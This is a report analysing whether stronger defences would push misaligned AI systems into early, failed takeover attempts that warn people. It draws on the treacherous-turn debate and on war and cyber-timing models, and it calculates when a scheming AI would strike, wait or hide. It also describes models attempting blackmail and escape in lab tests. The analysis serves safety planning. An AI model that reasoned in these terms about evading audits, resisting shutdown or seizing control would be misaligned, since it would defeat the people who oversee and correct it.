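# Whether hardened defences would make misaligned AI systems attempt takeover too early and be caught

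## The claim and the five steps it depends on

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, gains control over human affairs that people cannot win back. Much of the work on preventing this is about how to train AI systems not to attempt it and how to monitor them inside the companies that build them. Other work examines how well the world outside those companies, including computer networks, biological laboratories, power grids and public institutions, would withstand a hostile AI system.

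Better defences of this kind would make a takeover harder, and some people think they would also provide a warning. An AI system has something to lose by waiting if defences are steadily improving and its developers may replace it at any time. On this view, it may therefore attempt a takeover while it is still weak, and its visible failure would alert people before a stronger system arrives that could succeed.

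If this claim is right, a long period without a detected takeover attempt in a well-defended society is good news, because a dangerous system would probably have shown itself by now. If it is wrong, a capable system could still be waiting for a better opportunity, and people who trusted the argument would relax when they most needed to be careful.

### The terms

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Suppose a company trains a system to raise an investment fund's returns, but the system comes to pursue a high figure in the quarterly report instead. It will falsify the accounts whenever that is easier. Some misaligned systems might also hide their misalignment. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed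 system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods.

A takeover attempt is an action by an AI system aimed at gaining control that humans cannot later reverse. The fund's system would be attempting a takeover if it copied itself onto servers outside the company, moved money to pay for them and sabotaged the tools staff could use to shut it down. If it embezzled only to improve its figures, that would be fraud rather than a takeover attempt, and a court could undo most of it.

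Hardening means making society's systems harder to attack, and quicker to detect attacks and recover from them. An electricity company does a little of each when it separates its office network from the machines that run the grid, reviews every login to those machines, and keeps clean copies of the control software offline.

A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI system that gives people reason to expect worse and time to respond. The LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives the example of a model caught copying out its own weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. The post adds that some versions of this act would look too harmless to alarm anyone, and that by the time a model could do it, it might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way.

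### The five steps

For hardening to yield a warning that does any good, five things have to go right in turn:

1. A misaligned system makes a takeover attempt while it is still too weak to win.
2. People see the attempt.
3. Investigators trace it to a misaligned AI.
4. People who can change how AI is built or used act on it.
5. The lesson they draw still fits the next, stronger system.

The attempt listed first is premature, meaning that the system is more likely to fail than it would be if it could safely wait. A system might make such an attempt because it overestimates its strength, or because it correctly judges that its chances of success will only get worse. Hardening is supposed to work mainly through the second reason.

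An attempt can fail without being seen. If a system tries a stolen password, finds that it no longer works and stops, perhaps nobody will ever know. Good automatic defences can make this more common if they block the intrusion and nobody reads the log. The next step is attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and for what purpose. An intrusion by an AI system can look much like one by a criminal with the same tools, and an AI system that does damage through a programming fault has not attempted anything. The intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026 add evidence to the arguments about both visibility and attribution.

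Pessimists have the most evidence on whether people would then act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be fatal to humanity, list misbehaviour that researchers have seen in laboratory tests, including attempts at blackmail and at escaping the servers that hosted the model. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they describe humanity's response as "more or less, a collective shrug". They concede that these signs came in the least worrying way possible, which leaves open how people would react to harm outside a laboratory.

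A response can also address the wrong problem. The LessWrong post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* treats a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action, and the candidates it considers include AI-caused pandemics and cyber misuse against critical infrastructure. If criminals used AI to help cause a blackout, governments might well act. But they would learn about criminal misuse, and might limit who can use AI tools without changing how developers train and test the systems.

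The last step fails when a fix is too narrow. Suppose a company catches its AI system because the system copied files at an odd hour. If the company responds by training the next system not to copy files at odd hours, it has addressed only the behaviour it could already detect.

### Where the dispute began

The argument over whether weak systems would give themselves away goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". While an AI is weak it behaves cooperatively, and more so as it grows smarter. Once it is strong enough it strikes, "without warning or provocation", and begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. In this scenario, a safe system and a treacherous one behave alike while people could still intervene, and developers would be encouraged by steady improvement even in the treacherous one.

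Bostrom also considered a fast takeoff, in which AI reaches superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. People would have almost no time to deliberate, and their fate would depend on preparations they had already made. Hardened defences could still help as one of those preparations, but they could not produce useful warnings, because nobody would have time to act on them.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then building the open-source system OpenCog, took the opposite view. In a long review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) granted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn in principle, but said there was no reason to think it especially likely. He also thought researchers could study the question in AI systems well below human level, by finding out under what conditions such systems turn on their creators.

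Goertzel explained his reasons more clearly in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He considered a system that people teach human values, consistently and in real situations, as it grows from below human intelligence to human level. The system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Goertzel argued that it would very likely come to actually hold those values, because having them is simpler than faking them for a learner with limited resources, and a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain. The journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's), also makes the claim for systems that people teach interactively as their intelligence rises.

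The essay also includes an argument by Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, that bears more directly on early failure. Bostrom and others had worried about an AI that understands a request to make people happy but carries it out by wiring up their brains. Loosemore replied that a system so ready to ignore what it knows about its instructions would do so in other tasks too. It might write a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one, for example, and its makers would notice such failures long before it became dangerous.

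Later online debate called the two expectations the "treacherous turn" and the "sordid stumble". The second phrase does not appear in Goertzel's review, and it makes his position sound closer to the hardening claim than it is. Goertzel mostly expected well-taught systems to turn out decent, and such systems would not attempt a takeover. His view also implied that a system that failed to acquire human values would lack the spare capacity to hide the failure. That reasoning weakens as systems become more capable, since a system that meets every request easily has capacity left for pretence. The stumbles Loosemore had in mind were botched tasks in front of a programmer, not failed bids for power. The hardening claim requires a bid for power caused by pressure from outside the system, whereas Goertzel and Loosemore attributed stumbles to limits and flaws within it.

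The most damaging objection to the claim came a few years later from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development. On 26 March 2020 he posted a question on the AI Alignment Forum, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020), asking for events that would make a substantial share of governments and AI researchers much more worried about existential risk from AI. To count, an event had to change the minds of more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes, tries to conquer the world and gets no further than North Korea before people stop it.

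Kokotajlo thought this implausible for two reasons. The range of ability between "too stupid to do significant damage" of a frightening kind and too smart to fail is very narrow, so few systems would fall inside it. A system that did would probably realise it was in that range and wait. The most likely exception he could think of was a system with little to gain from waiting, which tried with a 1% chance of success, got part of the way and failed. He put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

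Much depends on requiring a single event to persuade half of all sceptics. One participant in the discussion replied that this was a great deal to ask, and that ordinary misconduct, such as AI employees embezzling or assistants threatening their users, could persuade people gradually. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of minor events that eventually won over most sceptics would serve just as well and was much more likely. His remaining argument applies only to single dramatic failures, which are the kind the hardening claim predicts.

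Hardening affects the narrow range because "too smart to fail" depends on what a system is up against. Stronger defences raise the upper edge, so more systems fall short of it. They also raise the lower edge, because a weak system has trouble doing anything frightening in a network that is hard to rob. The range widens only if the upper edge moves further than the lower one. Kokotajlo's other reason holds either way, because a system that knows it would lose can wait as easily in a wide range as in a narrow one, unless waiting puts it at a disadvantage.

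### What the steps come to together

The numbers here are invented to illustrate how the steps combine. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of going well, given that the earlier ones have, then one attempt has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of producing a useful warning. Seventy per cent is fairly generous for some of the steps. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the shrug, and people act on only one in five of the attempts they have seen and understood, the 17% falls to about 5%.

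Defences mostly affect when an attempt comes and whether anyone sees it. If hardening made every attempt premature and visible, and the other three steps each still had a 70% chance of success, one attempt would yield a useful warning 34% of the time. The rest of the time, the process would fail at the steps that depend on investigators, companies and governments.

Several attempts improve the odds. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one yields a useful warning is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 60%. But the attempts would not be independent. A handful of companies build the most capable systems by similar methods, so if one system is disposed to wait, the others probably are too. The same investigators would examine each incident with the same tools, and the same governments would weigh the findings under the same commercial pressure. One attempt also changes the next, since defenders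 look harder afterwards and other AI systems may learn how the failed attempt was detected.

Suppose each step still has a 70% chance of holding, but attribution, action and the fit of the lesson each hold for all five attempts or fail for all five. This would happen if they depended on lasting features of the institutions involved. The chance of at least one useful warning then drops from 60% to about 33%, and even a hundred attempts would raise it only to about 34%.

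More attempts also mean more chances for one to succeed. On the invented figures, 30% of attempts come from systems strong enough to have a chance of winning. If one in six of those succeeds, each attempt carries a 5% risk of takeover. Suppose there are up to five independent attempts, stopping after the first useful warning or takeover. The warning comes first about 55% of the time and the takeover about 16%, and neither happens in the remaining 29%. Anyone who welcomes early attempts for what they reveal is accepting a trade-off of this kind, and how favourable it is depends on how often a system that looks too weak to win turns out not to be.

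People may also misjudge whether an attempt has failed. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. When the AI in the game went rogue, they recognised what was happening, shut it down internationally and unplugged the servers. They still lost, because locking everything down took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers, and most of the players thought it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else from there. This is weak evidence about how a real incident would end, since the result of a game depends on its rules and the players' guesses.

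## How an attacker decides between striking now and waiting

A misaligned system would attempt takeover while too weak to win only if waiting looked worse to it than trying. Waiting can improve its chances by giving it time to find more weaknesses in the networks around it, gain more access or hide more copies of itself. But it may also lose the chance to act at all, because its developers may retrain it, replace it with a newer version or discover what it is planning. The replacement risk is the chance per unit of time that one of these happens before the system acts.

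Theorists of war have studied the same choice. When one state is gaining on another, the declining state has little reason to trust any deal the rising state offers, because the rising state could break it later from a stronger position. The declining state may therefore choose to fight early. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, takes this idea from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell and builds it into a model of bargaining between humans and AI. Mohseni considers a path on which AI becomes steadily more capable, which makes humans the declining side. The hardening claim instead requires the AI to be the declining side. A single system can be in that position even while AI as a whole gets stronger, because the system that replaces it will be more capable.

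Language models can at least express this reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises with language models. In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models talked about acting before the balance shifted, although at least one had read in its scenario that its opportunity might not come again.

### A rule for when to strike

A short calculation, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how an attacker might weigh striking now against waiting.

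Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt made at time t succeeds, and let h be the replacement risk, which stays constant. The chance that the system is still in place at time t is e^(−ht). If it plans to strike at time t, its overall chance of winning is therefore

e^(−ht) · p(t)

Suppose the system wants only to win. Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the best moment, which comes when

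p′(t) / p(t) = h

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of success. If a system's chance will rise from 10% to 15% in a month, waiting that month increases it by 50%, so the system will accept a fairly high risk of being replaced in the meantime. If its chance will rise from 80% to 84%, waiting increases it by only 5%, and a much smaller risk of replacement is enough to make it act now.

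To get a number out of the rule, suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then flattens out as it nears 100%. If k is the steepness of the curve, p′/p equals k(1 − p), and the system strikes when its chance of success reaches

p* = 1 − h/k

With k = 1 per month, the chance of success takes about 4.4 months to climb from 10% to 90%. With h = 0.25 per month, the system lasts four months on average. With these values, it strikes when its chance of success reaches 75%. If h is at least as large as k, the system loses more than it gains by waiting, even on the first day, so it strikes at once, however poor its odds.

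An attempt with a 75% chance of success is premature, because the system would wait for better odds if nothing threatened it, but three out of four such attempts succeed. People who hope to learn from failures need attempts that mostly fail. Under this rule an attempt fails with probability h/k, so the replacement risk h must be more than half the steepness k. If a company retires each system after a year on average, h is about 0.083 per month. A system then makes an attempt that will probably fail only if its chance of success would take more than about 26 months to climb from 10% to 90%.

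The table follows a system that starts with a 5% chance of success, on a curve with k = 1, under different replacement risks.

| Replacement risk per month | Strikes when its chance reaches | Replaced before it strikes | Strikes and wins | Strikes and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 77% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% | 6% | 19% |
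| 1.00 or more | 5%, at once | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Failed attempts are uncommon until the replacement risk is close to the steepness of the curve, and then they become very common. In the three middle rows, developers usually replace the system before it acts. That is good for everyone else, but nobody learns what the system would have done, and its successor may have the same aims.

The rule predicts the direction of a change in timing more reliably than the exact moment of a strike. With h = 0.25, a system that plans to strike when its chance of success reaches 75% wins 27% of the time, compared with 24% if it plans to strike at 50% and 25% at 90%. A system that knows its odds only roughly loses very little by acting anywhere in that range. The decision also depends on the system's own estimate of its chance. If it believes its chance is 75% when the true figure is 40%, its attempt will probably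 fail, at a replacement risk where most attempts would succeed if the estimate were correct.

One assumption that affects the result a good deal is that replacement comes at random. If the system instead learns that its developers will retire it in exactly two months, and nothing else threatens it until then, it will wait until the last day and strike whatever its odds. On the same curve, those odds will have risen from 5% to 28%. If replacement were random but also came after two months on average (h = 0.5), the system would wait until its odds reached 50%. A known retirement date is therefore more likely to provoke an attempt at poor odds than random replacement at the same average rate.

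The other assumption is that being replaced is as bad for the system as losing, but the system might expect its successor to share some of its goals. Suppose it values quiet replacement at a fifth of a win, and a failed attempt at nothing, since the failure would alert its developers. It then maximises e^(−ht) · (p(t) − 0.2). With h = 0.25, this raises the threshold from 75% to 81%. With h = 1, the system waits until its chance of success is 45%, instead of striking at once with a 5% chance.

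The online post *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* gives a reason why a weak system might act early. Such a system cannot be sure that it is the first at its level, since its training data are out of date and another company may already have built one. It therefore does not know whether its values will have any place in the future unless it secures one itself. But the same uncertainty could also be a reason to wait, because the system cannot rule out that another company's system wants something similar.

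### Saving a weapon for the right occasion

An attacker may also have a weapon that already works and have to decide which occasion is worth using it on. Axelrod and Iliev modelled this decision in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) for governments that stockpile zero-day exploits, which are ways into software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Using an exploit may reveal it, but if the government waits, the target may find and repair the flaw anyway.

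Their model has three main ingredients:

- The stakes, s, are how much the attacker would gain by using the weapon now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes come up, but not when.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that the weapon still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker holds it back.

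The attacker chooses a threshold T and uses the weapon whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let q be the chance that they are, G the average gain when they are, and w a discount factor, which reflects that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now. The value of holding the weapon is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers periods in which the attacker uses the weapon, gains G and may still have it afterwards. The second covers periods in which the attacker waits. Collecting the terms in V gives

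V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

A takeover attempt fits the model best with stealth set to zero, since a system that tried and failed would probably not get another chance. Persistence then corresponds to the system's chance of going one more period without being replaced. The stakes are what the system could achieve on a particular day. They would be high if its developers had left it running unsupervised on the servers that held its weights, and low while it was answering a customer's question.

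Suppose the roll of a fair six-sided die sets the stakes in each period, stealth is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. The formula gives these values:

| Use the weapon at stakes of | Value with persistence 0.9 | Value with persistence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 3.85 | **3.60** |
| 3 or more | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 4 or more | **4.20** | 3.23 |
| 5 or more | 3.99 | 2.62 |
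| 6 | 3.08 | 1.60 |

With persistence 0.9, the attacker does best to wait for a 4 or higher, because keeping the weapon is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.20, or about 3.4. With persistence 0.5, keeping it is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 3.60, or about 1.6, so the attacker does best to strike at a 2 or higher. This drop in persistence raises the chance of an attack in the first period from 50% to 83%.

Axelrod and Iliev also changed the die so that its faces were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the most important events in international affairs are far more important than typical ones. The more uneven the stakes, the longer an attacker should wait. With the same stealth and discount as above, an attacker with persistence 0.9 now waits for one of the top two faces, and even one with persistence 0.5 waits for one of the top three. An AI system that wants lasting control gains almost nothing from a small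 success, so its stakes are extremely uneven and it has good reason to wait even when it may not last long. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev note that a criminal who sells stolen card details has much the same stakes every day, and should attack as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

Stealth has the opposite effect to persistence. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold for striking in their calculations falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.7, because an attacker who expects to go undetected has no reason to save the weapon. Stealth and persistence both depend partly on how watchful the target is.

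Evidence on persistence in practice is mixed. The paper cites a finding that over three years other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That puts persistence close to 1, so an attacker loses little by waiting. By contrast, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about a thousand of the five thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-day exploits at once, and a repair to any of them might have weakened it. Axelrod and Iliev argue that its low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favoured using it quickly, as its makers apparently did. It went undetected for 17 months.

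The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which the paper attributes to Iran, looks more like the premature attempts that the hardening claim predicts. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but its programming errors suggested haste, the company noticed it promptly and the clean-up took four days. The paper explains the haste by Iran's wish to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet, not by a weapon that was about to expire. An AI system that cared only about eventual control would have no such motive. Cases like these can illustrate the model but hardly test it, since an early attack can always be explained afterwards by low persistence or high stakes.

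The choice between using a surprise now and saving it for later is older than computer warfare. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) analysed it for double agents, broken codes and new weapons, which all lose their value once the enemy knows about them. The paper includes a die game whose figures fit rules under which each roll costs $3.50 and stopping pays $3 per point on the die. The player does best by waiting for a 3 or higher, which earns $8.25 on average, compared with $7 for taking any roll and a loss of $3 for holding out for a 6. Waiting costs money in this game even though the game includes no risk that a weapon becomes useless before it is used.

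The 1979 paper adds that if the risk of losing the weapon is constant per year, the risk of losing it between opportunities is greater when they are rare. With the same replacement risk of 0.25 per month, a system that gets one opportunity a month has a persistence of about 0.78 per opportunity and, in the ordinary die game, should wait for a 3. If it gets an opportunity only every six months, persistence falls to about 0.22 and it should accept any roll. Rare opportunities can therefore make an attacker less willing to wait even when the replacement risk is unchanged.

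Axelrod warned, based on the model, that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes are large. An opponent who saves a double agent for important occasions doesn't reveal the deception on minor ones, so a long record of correct predictions is a poor guide to what the opponent will do when the stakes are large. The argument is close to the treacherous turn that Bostrom described 35 years later, but with people on both sides. The paper also suggests that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for surprise and deception, which counts against the expectation that more monitoring will reveal intentions.

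In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin object that the 2014 model is incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the losses that follow when a victim discovers an attack. Their example is the harm to US-German relations after the Germans discovered the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. They add that the model defines the stakes too loosely to be useful, since politicians in a heated dispute treat every situation as high-stakes, and that tomorrow's stakes ought to depend on today's. A government that followed the model might use its cyber weapons too early and too often.

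The objection about losses is easy to test with the die. Suppose the attacker loses 3 points each time it uses the weapon, whatever it gains. The best threshold rises from 4 to 5 with persistence 0.9, and from 2 to 4 with persistence 0.5. The loss makes the attacker more patient, especially if it would otherwise have struck early. For an AI system, the size of the loss depends on what it would lose by failing beyond what it was going to lose anyway. A system that expects to be deleted next month loses little if it is deleted today, but one that expects its successors to inherit its goals has more to lose, because a failed attempt could lead its developers to remove those goals from the whole line of models.

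Paulson and Griffin replace the stakes with a gain and a loss that can change over time. When both are constant or change at a fixed rate, the best policy is to use the weapon immediately or never. With stealth 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the attacker strikes at once if the immediate gain is more than nine times the loss it will suffer in each later period, and otherwise never strikes. Their formula mistakenly subtracts the full loss even if the weapon has stopped working before the attacker uses it, but correcting this does not change the now-or-never result. They find that waiting before striking can be best only when the gain fluctuates randomly. In these models, waiting makes sense when the occasion or the attacker's chance of success might improve.

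### An AI that expects to be shut down

The models of cyber weapons have a human attacker, but in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) the attacker is an AI. The AI earns a fixed reward in every time step while it runs, and it discounts later rewards by a factor w per step. In each step there is a chance h that humans shut it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. It can remove this risk permanently by taking over, at a one-time loss of C.

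Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 per step, w is the weight it gives each step's reward relative to the step before, h is its risk of being shut down at each step, and C is the reward it loses by taking over. Cooperating forever is then worth 1/(1 − w(1 − h)), and taking over now is worth w/(1 − w) − C. For a patient AI with w = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, cooperation is worth about 50 and takeover is worth 99 before subtracting C. It therefore takes over unless C is more than about 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with w = 0.9 and a 10% shutdown risk, takes over only if C is less than about 3.7 steps' worth. If C is zero, the AI prefers takeover whenever w is greater than (1 − √h)/(1 − h), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk. A very short-sighted AI keeps cooperating even if its shutdown risk is 50% at every step.

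Saklakov concludes that a far-sighted misaligned AI will seek to escape human control across a wide range of costs and shutdown risks. This conclusion depends on the explicit assumption that takeover always succeeds. Since the cost is also fixed, waiting only exposes the AI to more risk of shutdown, so in the model it acts at the first opportunity or never. Saklakov accepts in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI grew more capable over time.

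The model assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, so it cannot test the claim that hardened defences would lead to early, failed attempts that serve as warnings. It explains why an AI might want to take over and why the threat of shutdown strengthens that motive, but it cannot show that weak systems would try.

A small change to the model allows for failure. Suppose that takeover succeeds only some of the time, that a successful takeover involves no losses for the AI, that failure leaves it with nothing, and that waiting does not improve its chances. With w = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk, the AI attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above about 51%. If the shutdown risk is 10% per step, cooperation is worth only about 9, and the AI attempts a takeover at any chance above about 9%. Under these assumptions, a weak system with a high risk of shutdown does try, and nearly always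 fails. If its chances improve with time, it again has a reason to wait, and the rule p* = 1 − h/k is the better guide.

Saklakov also argues that there is no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by fighting and each side knows the other's incentives, because the humans will expect an attack and shut the AI down first. Their suspicion strengthens the AI's motive to attack, since a higher chance of shutdown makes cooperation worth less to it. But the assumption that each side knows the other's incentives is strong here, because people who understood an AI's incentives that well would not need a warning shot to know it was dangerous.

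## What hardening does to the timing of an attempt

An attacker that follows the stopping rule p* = 1 − h/k weighs its replacement risk, h, against how steeply its odds are rising, k. Better defences can change h, k, both or neither. Some bring an attempt forward, some postpone it, and some prevent it.

The table shows a system whose chance of a successful takeover starts at 5%. In the base case, k is 1 and h is 0.25 per month, and each other row adds one kind of defence. The numbers are again invented, and the percentages are approximate.

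| Effect of the defences | Strikes after | Odds when it strikes | Replaced first | Wins | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 4.0 months | 75% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Six-month delay | 10.0 months | 75% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Odds halved at every date | 4.0 months | 37.5% | 64% | 14% | 23% |
| Odds grow more slowly (k = 0.5) | 5.9 months | 50% | 77% | 11% | 11% |
| Better discovery of hidden misalignment (h = 0.5) | 2.9 months | 50% | 77% | 11% | 11% |
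| Odds never pass 37.5%, and staying compliant is worth 40% of a takeover | Never | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |

### Delays, limits and slower growth

Some defences only raise the skill that a takeover requires. When a power company repairs the flaws that every competent hacker knows about, an attacker has to become good enough to find new ones. Suppose this takes the system six months, after which its odds climb along the same curve as before. It still strikes when its odds reach 75%, because its rule depends on how fast the odds are growing, not on the date. But it has to last six months longer, and its chance of doing so is e^(−0.25 × 6), or about 22%. Successful and failed attempts both become much rarer, but three out of four of the remaining attempts still succeed.

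A more skilled successor with the same aims would start further along the curve, so the six months help most if people use them to improve training methods or build further defences.

Other defences limit what an attack can achieve, however skilled the attacker is. The attack on Saudi Aramco did not harm the company's critical infrastructure, which, as Axelrod and Iliev note, ran on isolated networks. If network separation halves the system's chance of success at every date, that chance still grows at the same proportional rate, so the system strikes on the same day as in the base case, with a 37.5% chance of success instead of 75%. Takeovers fall by half. Failed attempts rise from 9% to 23%, the most of any case in the table, although the defence does not make any of them come sooner.

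Recovery capacity should work similarly, since a takeover succeeds only if people cannot later reverse it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that societies must also be able to withstand their own emergency measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI. A government that cannot take such measures without greatly harming its own people may hesitate, which improves the AI's odds. The paper calls such preparations highly tractable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

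An air gap may only delay a stronger attacker. Stuxnet could load itself from a flash drive, so it did not need a network connection. An AI system that can persuade an employee to plug in a flash drive could get in the same way.

Defences can also slow the growth of the system's odds of success. Administrators repair some of its ways into other networks while it collects more, and monitoring forces it to work more cautiously. If this halves k to 0.5, the system strikes when its odds reach 50%, which takes 5.9 months. The attempt comes later than in the base case, but it is still premature because the odds are lower. Failed attempts rise only from 9% to 11%, because developers replace more systems during the longer wait.

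Axelrod and Iliev make an argument about individual flaws that is similar to the hardening claim. The more effort people put into finding unknown flaws, the less likely any one of them is to stay useful, so an attacker should use it sooner and for lower stakes. They also cite a study in which about 30% of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month. If an attacker's flaw has only a 0.3 chance of lasting another month, the best policy in the die game is to use it at once, whatever the stakes (with stealth 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, as before). But an AI system that loses one flaw can look for another, so patching slows it down but doesn't rule out a later attempt.

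Alert defenders also give an attacker a reason to hold back, because they are more likely to notice it. Good detection therefore has the opposite effect on timing from prompt patching, even though the same security team usually does both.

### Finding the system first

Audits, which examine an AI system's behaviour and inner workings for signs of hidden aims, and internal monitoring both raise the chance that developers discover those aims before the system acts. If they double the replacement risk to 0.5, the system again strikes when its chance of success reaches 50%, but after only 2.9 months. Its chances of winning and failing are the same as when the odds grow half as fast, because they depend only on the starting odds and the ratio of h to k.

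The audits provide more warnings than the failed attempts. If half of the replacement risk now comes from discovery, developers find about 39% of these systems before they attempt takeover, while 11% try and fail. An audit report might alarm people less than a failed attack, but it doesn't depend on an attack that could have succeeded.

This depends on audits finding systems that are trying to hide. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), people restrict AI systems that they judge to be "self-directed", meaning that they use their resources entirely for their own replication. Natural selection among the systems then favours real compliance only within a range of penalties. Penalties that are too weak do not discourage self-direction. When evaluation is imperfect, penalties that are too strong favour systems that merely appear compliant or evade control,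 which can happen without deliberate deception.

In the stopping rule, their result means h may rise a lot for systems that hide badly but hardly at all for those that hide well. Audits would then remove the systems that hide badly and leave the others, which would still strike at about 75%.

### Deterrence instead of a warning

In the calculations so far, the system lost nothing by trying, because replacement was as bad as failure. But a misaligned system might get part of what it wants by cooperating. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses this as an objection, taken from Sharadin, to the claim that misaligned AGI would make a takeover likely. The objection is that disempowering humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits for an AI, so we should not expect an AI to try it if the downsides are larger.

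Suppose a misaligned system values staying compliant 40% as much as a successful takeover, and places no value on a failed attempt. If defences keep its chance of success at or below 37.5%, an attempt is always worth less to it than compliance, so it never makes one. The defences then prevent a takeover, but no failed attempt reveals that the system is misaligned.

The outcome depends on where the odds level off. If defences halve the odds, as in the earlier example, the system would not strike at 37.5%, but its odds would still be rising towards 50%. It would wait and strike at about 48%, assuming quiet replacement is also worth 40% to it. It would be deterred for good only if its odds levelled off below 40%.

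The value of compliance also depends on the risk of shutdown. In Saklakov's model, an AI earns nothing after it is shut down. For a patient AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that loses nothing by taking over, compliance is worth about 41% of a successful takeover if the shutdown risk is 1.5% per step, and 17% if the risk is 5%. More thorough audits could therefore undo the deterrent effect of stronger networks by raising the risk of shutdown. If the risk rose from 1.5% to 5%, an AI with a 37.5% chance of success would go from staying quiet to finding an attempt worthwhile, and it would probably fail.

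Deterrence also requires the system to know about the defences. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how Japan's hidden strength failed to deter Russia in 1904. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were sure that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's leaders knew much more about the balance of forces, but the Russians would not have believed a mere announcement of Japan's strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

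Secret defences against AI could likewise lead to an attack that publicity would have prevented. In the example where the chance of success levels off at 37.5%, a system that did not know about the defences would wait until it believed its chance was 87%, then attack with a true chance of about 32%. About 20% of such systems would try and fail, and 10% would take over. None would try if they knew about the defences.

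A misaligned system that is deterred from attempting takeover behaves well, as an aligned one does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments, companies and the public complacent. If they then let the defences lapse, a system that had only been waiting would have its opportunity to attempt takeover.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests that a society vulnerable to losing control of AI could, at least in theory, hold off that outcome over time with several layers of testing, oversight and control, but somebody would have to keep paying for them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a state may choose to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. People could remove the threat from an AI system by shutting it down, but only if they suspected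 it.

### Defences that a system can see coming

Defences take time to build, and an AI system that can read the news may know they are coming. Suppose defenders keep improving, so that the system's odds of success fall at a proportional rate of 0.25 per month relative to what they would otherwise have been. This affects the timing of a strike in the same way as adding 0.25 to the replacement risk. The system strikes after 2.9 months instead of 4.0, and its true odds at that point are only 24%. Developers replace 52% of such systems before they strike, 11% strike and win, and 36% strike and fail.

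This case has four times as many failed attempts as the base case and less than half as many takeovers. It fits the hardening claim best of the cases calculated here. It requires defences that improve steadily and quickly, and a system that expects them to keep improving.

A single large improvement with a known completion date can have a different result. Suppose a system in the base case has reached odds of 20%, and new defences will permanently halve those odds a month from now.

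| Case | Replaced first | Wins | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defences | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| Defences come without notice | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| Defenders announce them a month ahead | 22% | 32% | 46% |

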